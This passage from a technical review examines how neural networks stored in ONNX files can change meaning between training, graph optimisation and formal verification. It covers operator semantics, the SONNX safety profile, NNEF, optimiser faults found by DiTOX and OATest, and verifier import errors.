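Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that the only valid way to convert one framework's layer to the other's is to add an explicit padding layer before the pooling. ONNX can represent both layers, because its MaxPool operator accepts a separate amount of padding for each side. The operator also has a shortcut attribute with the options SAME_UPPER and SAME_LOWER, which set where an odd row or column of padding goes. On the image above, SAME_UPPER gives Keras's result and SAME_LOWER gives PyTorch's, so confusing the two in the file would be enough to invalidate the proof.

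### Four levels of detail

The pooling example concerns the choice of mathematical function. Even when everybody agrees on the function, computers can return different numbers for it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research agency ONERA, want software on board an aircraft to reproduce the trained model. Their paper, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguishes four levels at which a document can describe a network, each including everything from the levels below it.

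| Level | What the description adds | Applied to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function | The exact sum |
| SL1 | Number types, and the result when a value is out of range | 32-bit floating point, with infinity for a sum that is too large |
| SL2 | The order of every operation on single numbers, and the approximations for functions such as exp | Compute both products, add them, then add b |
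| SL3 | The hardware and compiler, including how and when each result is rounded | Round after every step, or only after some of them |

Integer overflow shows why SL1 matters. A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so it cannot hold the result of 127 + 1. One program may return 127 and another may wrap around to −128. An SL1 description has to specify which result the operator returns, since the two differ by 255.

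At SL2 the concern is that the order of additions affects floating-point results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 if a program works from left to right. If it combines the last two terms first, it gets 0, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000. A layer may add thousands of terms, and fast programs often split the sum between processor cores and combine the partial sums at the end. The order of additions also matters for functions such as exp and tanh, because programs usually approximate them with polynomials.

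SL3 adds the effects of hardware. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes xy + z and rounds only once. On an imaginary machine with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 would give 0 with separate steps, since 1.0201 rounds to 1.02 before the subtraction. A fused instruction would give 0.0001. The compiler may determine which is used, and whether an intermediate result stays in a high-precision register or goes to memory, where it loses digits.

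Valot and colleagues place ONNX roughly at SL0. In their assessment, it describes each operator mathematically, but some definitions lack critical details. ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records the type of every tensor but does not define what happens when a result is outside that type's range. For floating-point numbers, the IEEE 754 standard defines much of this behavior, such as when an addition overflows to infinity. But the standard can't settle every case, because ONNX's operators are much larger than single additions and comparisons.

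ONNX does not clearly specify how some operators should handle NaN. For the list (2, NaN, 7, 4, 1), NumPy (Python's standard numerical library) and ONNX Runtime both returned 1 as the position of the largest value, counting from 0, while a user of Apache TVM found that TVM returned 2. TVM had a related fault in ReduceMax, which returns the largest value itself. The compiled code compared the largest value so far with the next one and kept the earlier value only if it was greater. A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so (NaN, 2) gave 2 but (2, NaN) gave NaN. Apache TVM (2026) fixed this by adopting NumPy's convention, which returns NaN wherever it appears in the list. Developers seem to treat NumPy as the unofficial authority when ONNX is unclear.

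Gaps at different levels have different consequences for a proof. Verifiers often reason in exact real arithmetic, so they need a complete description at SL0. Without one, the verifier and the product may compute unrelated functions, as in the pooling example. A gap at SL1 can be just as serious if values overflow, although a verifier that bounds every intermediate value may be able to rule this out. Differences at SL2 and SL3 are usually tiny, except in sums where large terms cancel.

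Valot and colleagues give some evidence of how large these smaller effects are. They exported two networks to ONNX, one that estimates a helicopter's weight and one that estimates the loads on it, and then produced 32-bit C programs for an embedded processor. For both networks, the largest deviation from the trained model was 0.0000007, over 4,288 test samples for weight and 2,000 for loads. When they ran the ONNX models with BF16, a 16-bit number type, the deviations rose to 0.02 and 0.01, more than the limits they had derived from each model's accuracy requirements. However, the networks were small, and they had switched off compiler optimisation. Rane's 32-bit conversions of larger networks showed larger deviations.

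### SONNX, a safety profile for ONNX

A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX more precisely. The result will be a safety-related profile, usually called SONNX (Safe ONNX). Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the French research organisation CEA and the University of Minho among the participants. In the 2026 talk *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as meeting the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from the ONNX standard. If the group succeeds, a model that follows the profile will still be an ordinary ONNX file that existing exporters and verifiers can use.

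SONNX has already published part of the work in *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of specifications, proofs and code for a limited set of operators, including addition, matrix multiplication and convolution. For each operator, the group first writes an informal specification with a description in words, a mathematical definition and worked examples. The specification also lists the restrictions on every input and attribute and shows which come from ONNX and which SONNX adds.

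Restrictions reduce the number of cases a specification has to cover. A profile could, for instance, ban the SAME_UPPER and SAME_LOWER shortcuts and require explicit padding on each side. Models would be slightly longer to write out, but readers could no longer confuse the two shortcuts. However, some valid ONNX models would fall outside the profile, and their developers would have to rewrite them or do without its guarantees.

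The next step is a formal specification in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. It has two levels:

- The abstract level defines the operator's mathematical result and ignores how a computer stores the numbers.
- The concrete level is a program with loops and arrays that a C compiler could handle. The group proves that this program refines the abstract definition, meaning that it always returns a result that the definition allows.

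For max pooling, an abstract definition would state that each output is the largest pixel value in its window. The concrete program would store the image as one long array, calculate where each row begins, and loop over the pixels. If the loop started each window one row too early, the output would still have the right shape, but the proof that the program matches the definition would fail. Such a proof is a much stronger check than running examples because it covers every permitted input.

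Why3 breaks each proof into small logical statements and sends them to automatic solvers. SONNX uses Alt-Ergo by default, with Z3 and cvc5 as alternatives. For some statements, a person has to choose intermediate steps, and the repository stores these choices so that others can replay the proof with the same versions of the tools. Why3 then generates C code from the concrete program.

Critical Software reports that two papers from this work were accepted at events in 2026. The one on operators, for the verification symposium SAIV, also shows how to prove properties of a network, such as robustness, within the same framework. The repository's example is a very small network, logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Still, the approach is promising for translation, because if the proof and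 the C code both come from one definition of each operator, the verifier and the product can't differ in how they handle padding or in what an axis means.

The other paper, for the OVERLAY workshop, concerns whole graphs. Its abstract definition allows nodes to run in any order, as long as each node's inputs are ready before it runs. In the torch.max example from the previous section, either ReduceMax or ArgMax could run first, since both take the same matrix as input. The researchers then prove that a concrete implementation is deterministic and gives the correct result.

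Critical Software also proposes using the verified code as an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers for testing faster programs. This may be its most practical use in the near term. Even if it were too slow for the product, verified code developed separately would be a much better reference than a second verifier that shares a library with the first.

Even with the proofs, people have to judge whether the abstract definition matches the intended meaning of ONNX's documentation and PyTorch's actual behavior. Why3's code generator and the C compiler could also introduce errors after the proof. SONNX compiles the generated files with a standard compiler, but only to check that their syntax is valid.

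*Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, tried to close part of this gap by checking C code derived from the Why3 specifications. Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C programs, proved all 325 required statements for LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This result is limited because the proof for the whole network represents each operator only by a contract, a list of what it requires and guarantees, without its code. The proof establishes that the program never reads or writes outside its arrays, that its 27 intermediate buffers don't overlap, and that tensor shapes match from layer to layer.

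Sá and colleagues proved full functional correctness for three operators (Clip, Where and MatMul). They leave convolution arithmetic and rounding analysis to future work, and their list of functional guarantees doesn't mention pooling. A proof about shapes and memory would not reveal the wrong padding in the earlier example, because both versions return a 2×2 result.

The complete SONNX profile does not exist yet, and Roy and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the working group had announced no release date. Engineers can consult the published specifications for individual operators but can't require suppliers to comply with the complete profile.

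### NNEF as an alternative to ONNX

Another option is a different format. Gauffriau and colleagues evaluated several and chose the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) because Khronos, the industry consortium behind it, made a serious effort to define operations formally in the public specification. An NNEF model is a readable text file with one instruction per line, plus separate files for the weights. Each instruction includes its settings. For example, a pooling instruction lists the padding before and after each dimension and the treatment of the border.

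The specification also breaks large operations into smaller ones. It defines max pooling in pseudo-code that first finds the position of the largest value in each window, then reads the values at those positions. Gauffriau and colleagues show that the pseudo-code matches the mathematical definition of padding followed by pooling.

They found that NNEF lacks an important formal definition of how a sequence of instructions runs. They supplied one using Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places. Each variable is a place, and a token there means that the variable's value is ready. An instruction can run when all its inputs have tokens, and it then puts tokens in the place for its output. The instructions can therefore run in any valid order, not only the order in the text file.

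This matters when a product splits one network across several chips. Aircraft developers may need to certify the part on a processor as software and the part on a programmable circuit as hardware. Gauffriau and colleagues extended NNEF to describe such a split and showed formally that the connected parts behave like the original network. As a demonstration, they implemented a specification in CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics processors, on an embedded computer called Xavier. They restricted the work to networks without loops.

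NNEF is clearer than ONNX about settings such as padding, but the verification field has standardised on ONNX. A team that certified an NNEF model would therefore probably have to translate it to ONNX for verification. A model may also pass through ONNX between training and NNEF. The LeNet-5 example that Gauffriau and colleagues print probably did. Its graph is called torch_jit_export, a name that PyTorch's older exporter gave to its ONNX graphs.

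Claire Pagetti of ONERA co-wrote both the NNEF paper and the later one by Valot and colleagues, which uses ONNX. The later paper gives ONNX's wide support among training frameworks as the reason. ONERA and Airbus also take part in SONNX, so some of the people who once preferred NNEF are now trying to repair ONNX. That seems more likely to help verification, because a precise format is of little use if the tools can't read it.

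### Other ways to give ONNX a precise meaning

Researchers have also written precise definitions outside the ONNX project. In TorchLean, George and colleagues define networks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A short Python program reads the ONNX file and the property to be verified, and writes a compact description of both. Lean then computes bounds on the network's outputs and reports the network as safe only if the bounds rule out a violation.

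Lean defines each operator exactly, but the Python program has to choose the right definition. If it treated an opset 11 Softmax as version 13, Lean would correctly prove a theorem about the wrong network. George and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that people should audit the Python step. The audit is manageable because an engineer can compare the compact description with the ONNX graph node by node.

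Roy and colleagues define the VNN-LIB 2.0 property language relative to an abstract "network theory", which somebody has to fill in with the meaning of a particular ONNX version. The language still depends on ONNX, but this definition makes the dependence explicit.

### Coverage and the cost of new opsets

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a system for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, counts 193 ONNX operators. CAISAR's internal format supports only a subset of these, based on opset 13, and the paper has to supply its own informal definitions for the operators it uses. SONNX's published proofs also cover a small part of the standard.

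A count out of 193 overstates the gap for many verification problems. The toy network and the ACAS Xu networks need only a few operators. Precise definitions of a few dozen operators might cover most networks that today's verifiers can handle. Coverage matters more for networks with unusual layers, where an ambiguity is also most likely to go unnoticed.

Tools that don't attempt formal proof can cover far more operators. emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) announced a generator that translates ONNX models into C and supports every operator in opset 25, though not yet every number type. An engineer who needs a tool that covers many operators but also wants strong evidence that the code is correct could generate the code this way and test it against verified operators where those exist.

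Missing operators often lead to extra translation steps. Valot and colleagues' weight estimator uses the LSTM operator to process a series of measurements over time. None of the C code generators they considered supported that operator, so they rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. They also report that they always had to adjust exported ONNX files to suit the code generators. They found very close agreement in tests afterwards, but each adjustment could have changed the function.

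New opsets add to the work of writing a formal specification. Qualcomm's *supported onnx ops*, a compatibility list for the company's chips, includes eight versions of Cast, an operator that only converts between number types, with the latest in opset 24. Convolution has three versions. Many revisions only add number types, and a formal specification might need only small changes for those. Others, such as Softmax 13, keep the operator's name and attribute but change the values it computes, so somebody has to read every revision to find out which kind it is.

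Qualcomm's list also amounts to a private profile. For example, it allows Dropout only in test mode. Each manufacturer that publishes such a list solves part of the problem for its own product, but the restrictions differ between suppliers, and a verifier may accept models that the chip's software does not. A shared profile would let verifier developers and chip manufacturers work from the same rules.

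The simplest protection against new opsets is to choose one and keep it for the life of a project. ONNX bans changes to published operators, so a correct specification of Softmax 11 stays correct. However, a newer exporter or runtime may not handle the chosen opset well, as with TVM's treatment of older Softmax nodes. Converting the file to a newer opset may solve that problem, but it rewrites the graph, so the team has to check that the new file still computes the same function.

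## How do graph optimisers change a model without warning?

An engineer chooses to rewrite a graph when converting a file to a newer opset, but programs called graph optimisers rewrite graphs without being asked, to make a network run faster or use less memory. They work in passes, each of which searches the graph for one pattern of nodes and replaces it with a more efficient one that should compute the same function.

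The ONNX Optimizer, which belongs to the official ONNX project, has 47 passes. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of pass | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Merges neighbouring nodes | `fuse_bn_into_conv` merges batch normalisation into the convolution before it |
| Elimination | Removes nodes that have no effect | `eliminate_nop_transpose` removes a transpose that leaves the dimensions in order |
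| Rewrite, in a narrower sense | Changes the graph's structure for compatibility | `rewrite_input_dtype` changes the number type of an input |

By default, the tool runs only the fusion and elimination passes. In the toy network, a fusion pass could merge the last MatMul and the Add into one Gemm node, which multiplies matrices and adds a bias. The graph would then have three nodes instead of four and still compute the same y. Many optimisers also do constant folding, which means they calculate any part of the graph that doesn't depend on the input and store the result.

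### Where optimisers run by default

According to PyTorch, its current exporter optimises models by default and always folds constants. The older exporter seems to have merged layers. A user of PyTorch 1.8.1 reported in *Torch.onnx.export overwrites param names after conv+bn fusion* that some parameters had new names in the ONNX file, and traced the change to what looked like a fusion of convolution and batch normalisation.

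The ONNX Simplifier, a popular tool for tidying exported files, builds on the ONNX Optimizer and can have the same faults. If an engineer simplifies a file so that a verifier will accept it, but the product uses the original file, any error introduced by the simplification affects only f_V.

ONNX Runtime has a separate optimiser with three levels. The basic level removes redundant nodes and computations, and the extended level adds more complex fusions. The layout level changes how image data is arranged in memory, and these changes may depend on the hardware, according to ONNX Runtime's *mobile performance tuning*. ONNX Runtime enables all three levels by default and normally applies them before it runs the model, though it can also save the optimised graph to disk. The deployed build can therefore compute a different function from the one the file describes, and a checksum would not detect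 the difference because the file is unchanged.

Updating the runtime can also change which rewrites it applies. In February 2026, the ONNX Runtime change *Sync optimizer opset versions with CPU kernel registrations* extended several fusions to opset 22 and above. A model that uses one of those opsets may run unfused in one version of the runtime and fused in the next.

The *onnxruntime.SessionOptions Guide* describes the basic optimisations as always safe, and recommends turning all optimisations off when diagnosing wrong results. Turning them off is also sensible when checking an export. PyTorch's verify option runs the exported model in ONNX Runtime, so with the default settings a mismatch could come from the runtime's optimiser instead of the exporter.

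### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

A convolution multiplies inputs by weights and adds a bias. With a single weight, it computes z = wx + b. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode then computes

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Substituting wx + b for z and collecting the terms that contain x gives y = w'x + b', where

w' = γw/√(σ² + ε) and b' = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

An optimiser can therefore delete the normalisation node and store w' and b' in the convolution. A real convolution has many weights per output channel, and the optimiser multiplies all of a channel's weights by the same factor. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* describes a tool that also folds batch normalisation into Gemm nodes and some transposed convolutions.

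Folding is valid only if batch normalisation is in evaluation mode and no other node uses z. Suppose z is 4, normalisation turns it into y = 1, and a later node adds z and y to get 5. After folding, the convolution produces 1 directly and z no longer exists. If the optimiser then connected both inputs of the addition to the new convolution, the result would be 2 instead of 5.

The optimiser also needs the right ε. This constant is tiny, but it matters when the variance is tiny too. If γ = w = 1 and σ² = 0.001, then:

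- with ε = 10⁻⁵, w' = 1/√0.00101 ≈ 31.5;
- with ε = 10⁻³, w' = 1/√0.002 ≈ 22.4.

ONNX's default epsilon for batch normalisation is 10⁻⁵, but the EfficientNet image classifier in *Error occured to EfficientNet in structure after prerequisite_optimize pass*, a question on Apache TVM's forum, uses 10⁻³. A tool that ignored the attribute in that file and used the default would make the weight in this example 41% too large. TVM made the same kind of mistake with Gelu's attribute.

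An error of this size can reverse a verdict. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 0.1, b, μ and β are all zero, and the property is that y never exceeds 2.5. The property holds with the correct ε of 10⁻³, where y reaches at most 2.24, but fails with the default ε, where y reaches 3.15.

Ordinary tests may not reveal the mistake, because its size depends on the variance. For σ² = 1, the two values of ε give weights that differ by only 0.05%. A network with few low-variance units could return almost the same outputs on most test images.

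### A correct rewrite can still change the rounding

The folded and unfolded formulas are equal for real numbers, but a computer rounds at different points in each. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, with w = γ = 1, b = β = 0, μ = 100 and √(σ² + ε) = 3. For x = 101, the original network subtracts 100, divides by 3 and returns 0.333. The folded network stores w' = 0.333 and b' = −33.3. It multiplies 0.333 by 101, rounds the result to 33.6, adds −33.3 and returns 0.3, which is 10% lower than the original output.

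32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so the differences are usually far smaller. They are largest where the mean is large compared with the spread, because folding then produces two large terms that nearly cancel.

Folding also changes the stored weights, so a mismatch between the trained and optimised weights doesn't by itself mean that the optimiser is faulty. Hua, a TVM user, noticed that compilation had changed a weight from 2.1122932 to 2.1122828. The change disappeared when Hua removed batch normalisation or chose a lower optimisation level. Folding probably explains the change. If γ = 1, σ² = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, folding multiplies the weight by 0.999995 and gives 2.1122826, which is within one 32-bit rounding step of what Hua saw.

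### Testing the ONNX Optimizer on 130 models

Louloudakis and Rajan built DiTOX, a tool first called OODTE, to test whether the ONNX Optimizer preserves the behaviour of real models. They presented the work at the compiler conference CC 2026. The 130 models they tested came from the public ONNX Model Hub and used opsets up to 12.

DiTOX optimises each model with the default passes, runs the original and optimised versions in ONNX Runtime on the same inputs, and compares the outputs. For the vision models, the inputs were 5,500 images. If the optimiser crashes or the outputs differ, DiTOX returns to the original model and creates 47 versions, each with a single pass applied. It compares each version with the original to find the pass responsible. This method needs no knowledge of the optimiser's code, but it can miss faults that appear only when one pass works on another's output.

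| Result with the default passes | Models affected |
|---|---|
| Optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model | 12 of 130 (9.2%) |
| Outputs differed, image classifiers | 28 of 93 (30%) |
| Outputs differed, object detection and segmentation | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Outputs differed, text models | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Outputs differed, all models | 34 of 130 (26%) |

Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them new. Some affected the optimiser as a whole, and the others involved nine of its 47 passes. Twelve of the faults caused crashes, one left unused weights in the file, and two changed the outputs of models that still ran.

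The 26% figure probably exaggerates the danger. For classifiers, DiTOX compared the order of the top one, five and ten labels, and counted an image as different if the order changed at all. The top label never changed. In six of the 13 affected architectures that Louloudakis and Rajan list, the top ten changed for one image in 5,500 (about 0.02%). Rounding could easily cause this, since labels near the bottom of a top ten often have almost equal scores. Folding changes the rounding even when the number type stays the same, though Louloudakis and Rajan regard any difference as unexpected because the passes don't reduce numerical precision.

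The changes in a version of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, are harder to explain. Its top five predictions changed for 2% of images and its top ten for 13%, or about 700 images. The raw scores would have been more informative, because rankings don't show how far the scores moved. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic would also help to identify the cause. Differences due to rounding should shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions, while a wrong formula or constant would produce the same error.

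The object-detection figures are also puzzling. The boxes that the two versions of YOLOv3 drew around objects overlapped by 84.8% on average, yet the versions scored 99.45% on a measure of matching detections, averaged over several overlap thresholds of up to 90%. Both figures could be right if images without detected objects counted as zero overlap. In that case, the boxes may have moved much less than the 84.8% average suggests.

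### Two faults that changed outputs

The ONNX Optimizer silently changes the format version of older files from 3 to 4. This fault affects models in opsets 7 to 9, which make up about 41% of the Hub. Louloudakis and Rajan blame it for the differences in 11 of the 13 architectures, including ResNet50.

Changing a model's version number doesn't alter its arithmetic, so something else must cause the different output. The cause may be ONNX Runtime's own optimiser. Format version 3 required files to list every weight among the graph's inputs, and version 4 dropped that requirement. If a version 4 file still lists a weight as an input, a user may replace it when running the model, so a runtime can't safely treat it as a constant and fold it. PyTorch's exporter leaves weights out of the inputs by default, which allows better optimisation according to its documentation. ONNX Runtime may therefore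 have folded the weights in the original model but not in the optimised one. Louloudakis and Rajan don't report turning the runtime's optimiser off, so some of the differences they measured could come from its rounding.

The other fault is in `fuse_bn_into_conv`. In some models the pass adds several nodes that compute the batch-normalisation formula, instead of producing a single convolution with new weights. *Pass "fuse_bn_into_conv" results in problematic graph and affects results* (researcher-no-name, 2025), apparently the study's own bug report, explains that this happens when the convolution has stored weights but no stored bias. If it has both, the pass leaves the layer unchanged.

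In EfficientNet-Lite4, this fault changed the top ten predictions for 1% of images. However, several nodes with the right constants can compute the same function as one convolution, and neither the paper nor the bug report identifies a wrong constant. Rounding is therefore a possible explanation here too.

The results for SSD, an object detector, are more worrying, but the bug report and the final paper disagree about them. In the bug report, from March 2025, the top label changes in 3.4% of cases and the detection score falls by up to 5.5%. In the final paper, from January 2026, the top label never changes and the score is 99.99%. The paper doesn't explain the revision. If the earlier figures are correct, rounding is unlikely to have caused them.

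The bug report was still open and had no replies in October 2025. The final paper says that the developers acknowledged the faults and were investigating the version change, but it lists no fixes. Teams that use the ONNX Optimizer or the ONNX Simplifier should assume that the faults remain until their own tests show otherwise.

### Fusions in ONNX Runtime

*OTX*, Narsipur's student project from December 2025, ran similar tests on ONNX Runtime's optimiser, using 15 models on an Nvidia graphics processor. Two models failed to run at the extended optimisation level because the fused convolution did not support their activation functions. Narsipur found no change in any model's accuracy, although full optimisation raised one object detector's precision from 0.59 to 0.60. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal outputs that optimisation left a model unchanged, because the model can gain one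 correct answer and lose another.

In the models it altered substantially, the optimiser cut the number of nodes by 45% on average at its default setting and removed nearly all the batch-normalisation nodes. Optimisation also reduced the share of ResNet50's nodes that ran on the GPU from 100% to 6.4%, because the GPU couldn't run the new node types. The rest ran on the CPU, which may round differently.

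In Narsipur's tests, full optimisation noticeably changed the speed of seven models. Six ran 1.8 to 4 times slower, and one ran almost eight times faster. Speed is the usual reason to leave an optimiser on, so some teams could probably turn it off without losing much speed, but they should measure this on their own hardware.

ONNX Runtime's developers have fixed some fusions that ran when they shouldn't have. For example, *Fix shape conv fuse opt* corrected one that merged convolutions with a later addition and ReLU even though other nodes still needed the intermediate values. This is the same kind of mistake as deleting z in the earlier example.

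Another fix, in 2026, concerned quantised models, which store numbers as integers with a scale. For example, the integer 100 with a scale of 0.01 represents a bias of 1. The fused convolution ignores the bias's scale and uses the product of the input's and weights' scales instead. If those are 0.1 and 0.05, the product is 0.005, and the same integer becomes a bias of 0.5. Before fusing, the optimiser had checked only that the bias was a 32-bit integer. ONNX Runtime's *fix(quantization): validate bias scale in QDQ Conv → QLinearConv fusion* makes it skip the fusion if the bias's scale differs from that product by more than 1%. A smaller mismatch can still change a bias by up to about 1%.

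### Building tests around each optimisation

A randomly generated network rarely contains the exact pattern that triggers an optimisation pass. For instance, one TVM pass applies only when a network reorders the dimensions of two tensors and then joins them. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NNSmith, the generator that Jajal and colleagues used to test exporters, reached only about 25% of the branches in TVM's optimisation code in 12 hours.

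The tool OATest starts from the tests that developers wrote for each optimisation. It extracts the pattern of nodes from each test and inserts it into a random network, adding nodes where the shapes or number types don't match. It then checks for crashes and for outputs that change with the optimisation settings or hardware. In 12-hour comparisons, OATest found 42 bugs and NNSmith found five.

In two weeks on each program, OATest found 40 new bugs in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of the 56 and had fixed 24 by the time the paper appeared. Of the confirmed bugs, 36 caused crashes and six gave inconsistent results. Developers had fixed the three inconsistency bugs in TVM but not the three in ONNX Runtime.

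Five of the 33 confirmed bugs in the optimisations themselves involved more than one optimisation. In one case, a TVM pass gave wrong results only when it ran twice, because its first run had modified part of the graph that it should have copied. The fix changed more than 600 lines of code. DiTOX applies each pass once, so it could not have isolated this fault.

Shen and colleagues ignored output differences below 0.001 to avoid counting rounding as a bug. That threshold is reasonable for finding bugs, but it also hides small errors in the function itself. For example, it would miss a mix-up of the two Gelu formulas at x = 1. Teams that rely on a proof with a small margin need a stricter limit.

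### What a proof of a rewrite rule covers

Tests can't cover every network, so a proof that a rule is always correct would be better. The batch-normalisation algebra is already such a proof, and it holds for all real inputs and all constants with σ² + ε > 0.

However, that proof covers only the formula, not the program that applies it. Both of ONNX Runtime's repaired fusions used a valid rule without checking that its conditions held. A proof would have prevented those mistakes only if it had covered the code that decides when a rule applies, including how that code reads attributes such as ε and treats other nodes that use the same value.

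The type of arithmetic also limits what a proof can establish. Removing a transpose that does nothing leaves every bit of the output unchanged, but folding batch normalisation preserves the result only in real arithmetic. Some rules that hold for all real numbers fail badly in floating point. For example, replacing 0 × x with 0 changes the result from NaN to 0 if x has overflowed to infinity. A proof over the real numbers is enough for a verifier that uses exact arithmetic, but somebody must still bound the rounding error in the deployed model.

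SONNX's formal definitions of operators and graphs could support proofs of this kind, because they specify exactly what it means for two graphs to compute the same function. Its published proofs cover operators and graph execution, but not optimiser passes.

Checking one optimised network is often easier than proving the optimiser correct. For batch normalisation, an engineer can calculate w' and b' from the unoptimised file in 64-bit arithmetic, compare them with the weights in the optimised file, and check that no other node used the deleted value. The engineer must repeat the check after every export, and needs a saved copy of the optimised graph. With ONNX Runtime, the engineer must save that copy to disk on the hardware that the product will use.

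## How do verifiers load an ONNX file and attach a property to it?

A verifier builds its own copy of the network, f_V, from the ONNX file, which includes any earlier graph rewrites, and a mistake in this step changes f_V. It reads the property from a separate file, usually written in the VNN-LIB language. A mistake here doesn't affect f_V, but it changes which inputs the proof covers or which outputs count as violations, so the verifier can correctly prove a different property from the one intended.

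### Routes from the file to the verifier's copy

Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its tool in the 2026 competition. These tools, and Marabou, which did not enter, build their internal copies of the network in quite different ways.

| Verifier | How it handles the ONNX file |
|---|---|
| Marabou | Parses the nodes itself and turns them into equations and constraints |
| α,β-CROWN | Converts the file back to PyTorch, then builds a graph with a bounding rule for each operation |
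| NNV | Imports the file into MATLAB, then converts MATLAB's layers into its own |
| ACT | Translates the network and property into its own intermediate form |
| Agate | Merges the network and property into a single model |
| nnenum | Passes sets of values through the linear layers that ONNX Runtime supports |
| SobolBox | Runs the model on chosen inputs and builds no copy |

Before α,β-CROWN verifies a network trained in PyTorch, an exporter turns the PyTorch operations into ONNX nodes, and a second converter turns those nodes back into PyTorch operations. The second converter can introduce the same kinds of errors as the exporter, and the export tests described earlier don't cover it.

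NNV similarly loads the file through MATLAB. Its developers have also written a Python successor, n2v, which works with PyTorch. Running both tools on the same file is an easy way to look for import errors, because they use similar proof methods but probably share little of the code that reads the network.

For the toy network, where the property is y > 0.25, Agate could append nodes that compute 0.25 − y and then search for an input that makes the result zero or more. It would then analyze a single network that includes the property, but that network would differ from the one in the file.

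An intermediate form lets several verifiers share one import step, as in DNNV, a framework for running different verifiers on the same problem. Spek (2023), in *Auto-Verify*, notes that simplifying a network's graph without changing its meaning allows more verifiers to accept it. CAISAR also parses ONNX into its own graph, and it can write a new ONNX file for the verifier it calls. Sharing the import step saves work, but an error in that step affects every verifier that uses it, so their agreement is then only weak evidence that the result is correct.

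SobolBox avoids import errors by executing the file directly, but it can't prove anything this way. It reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, and its developer calls such verdicts high-confidence but unsound.

Some verifiers' import code is hard for outsiders to audit. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is closed source, so users have to judge that code by its results.

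### Operators that a verifier does not support

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) grouped benchmarks by the layer types that verifiers could handle and found that most algorithms supported only networks with ReLU. Coverage has grown since then, but unevenly. Bright, new in 2026, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, while α,β-CROWN also handles transformers and trigonometric functions.

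A new version of a verifier can also drop support for models that an earlier version handled. Zhou and colleagues had to test the 2023 version of Marabou on vision transformers because the 2024 version no longer supported them. A team that plans to repeat a proof years later should therefore keep the version of the verifier it used.

If a verifier can't represent an operator exactly, the safest response is to refuse it, and the next safest is to replace it with bounds that contain it. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the sigmoid function stays within 0.02 of the line 0.5 + 0.25x, so a verifier can replace it with the band from 0.02 below the line to 0.02 above it. If the property holds for everything in the band, it holds for the sigmoid, so the proof applies to the ONNX file. However, the verifier may fail to prove a true property. Replacing the sigmoid with the line alone would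 look similar in the code, but a proof about the line may not hold for the sigmoid.

Skipping a node is sometimes correct, as with dropout in a model exported in evaluation mode. Ignoring an attribute is more dangerous because the verifier appears to support the operator.

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) introduced VNN-LIB 1.0 in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. They listed 21 supported ONNX operators and left out others because they wanted the meaning of each one to be well understood. The list includes Softmax and Dropout, so a verifier still needs to know the opset and the training mode to determine which function the network computes.

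König and colleagues also point out that developers adapt their verifiers to the competition's benchmarks in advance, whereas most users run a verifier without modifying it. A good competition score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will correctly import a network from outside those benchmarks.

### Few import faults on record

Published reports document very few import faults. The clearest case is in auto_LiRPA, which treated every average-pooling window as moving by its own width. Zhou and colleagues were somewhat lucky to find it. They had three networks, each with this pooling layer and at least one hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made false claims about two of them, but neither made a false claim about the third, which had ten hidden counterexamples. A benchmark with only that network would have missed the fault.

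Other recorded faults concern the property rather than the network. Troxell and colleagues found one in how an open-source verifier handled "or". Suppose a classifier should always choose class 0. A counterexample is any input for which class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. The verifier checked the two classes in turn, but a negative result for class 2 could override a positive result for class 1. The tool could then wrongly report that no counterexample existed. The developers accepted a fix.

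In 2026, Agate's property parser did not support strict inequalities, which limited the properties users could check. A late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples also made them invalid. This produced false alarms, which are easy to expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

The competition's results contain many more errors. In the regular track, Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate produced 955 of them, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. The report doesn't separate import errors from faults in reasoning, property handling or output, so these figures don't measure how common import errors are.

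There are several reasons why silent import errors could be more common than the record suggests:

- A verifier that loads the wrong network can still give the right answer. If the property is true of both networks, the tool earns full points.
- A false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. The benchmark's creators had filtered out most problems with findable counterexamples to make it harder, which also made it a poor test of soundness.
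- Entrants share code. The baseline tool SuperSimple, for instance, also relies on auto_LiRPA.
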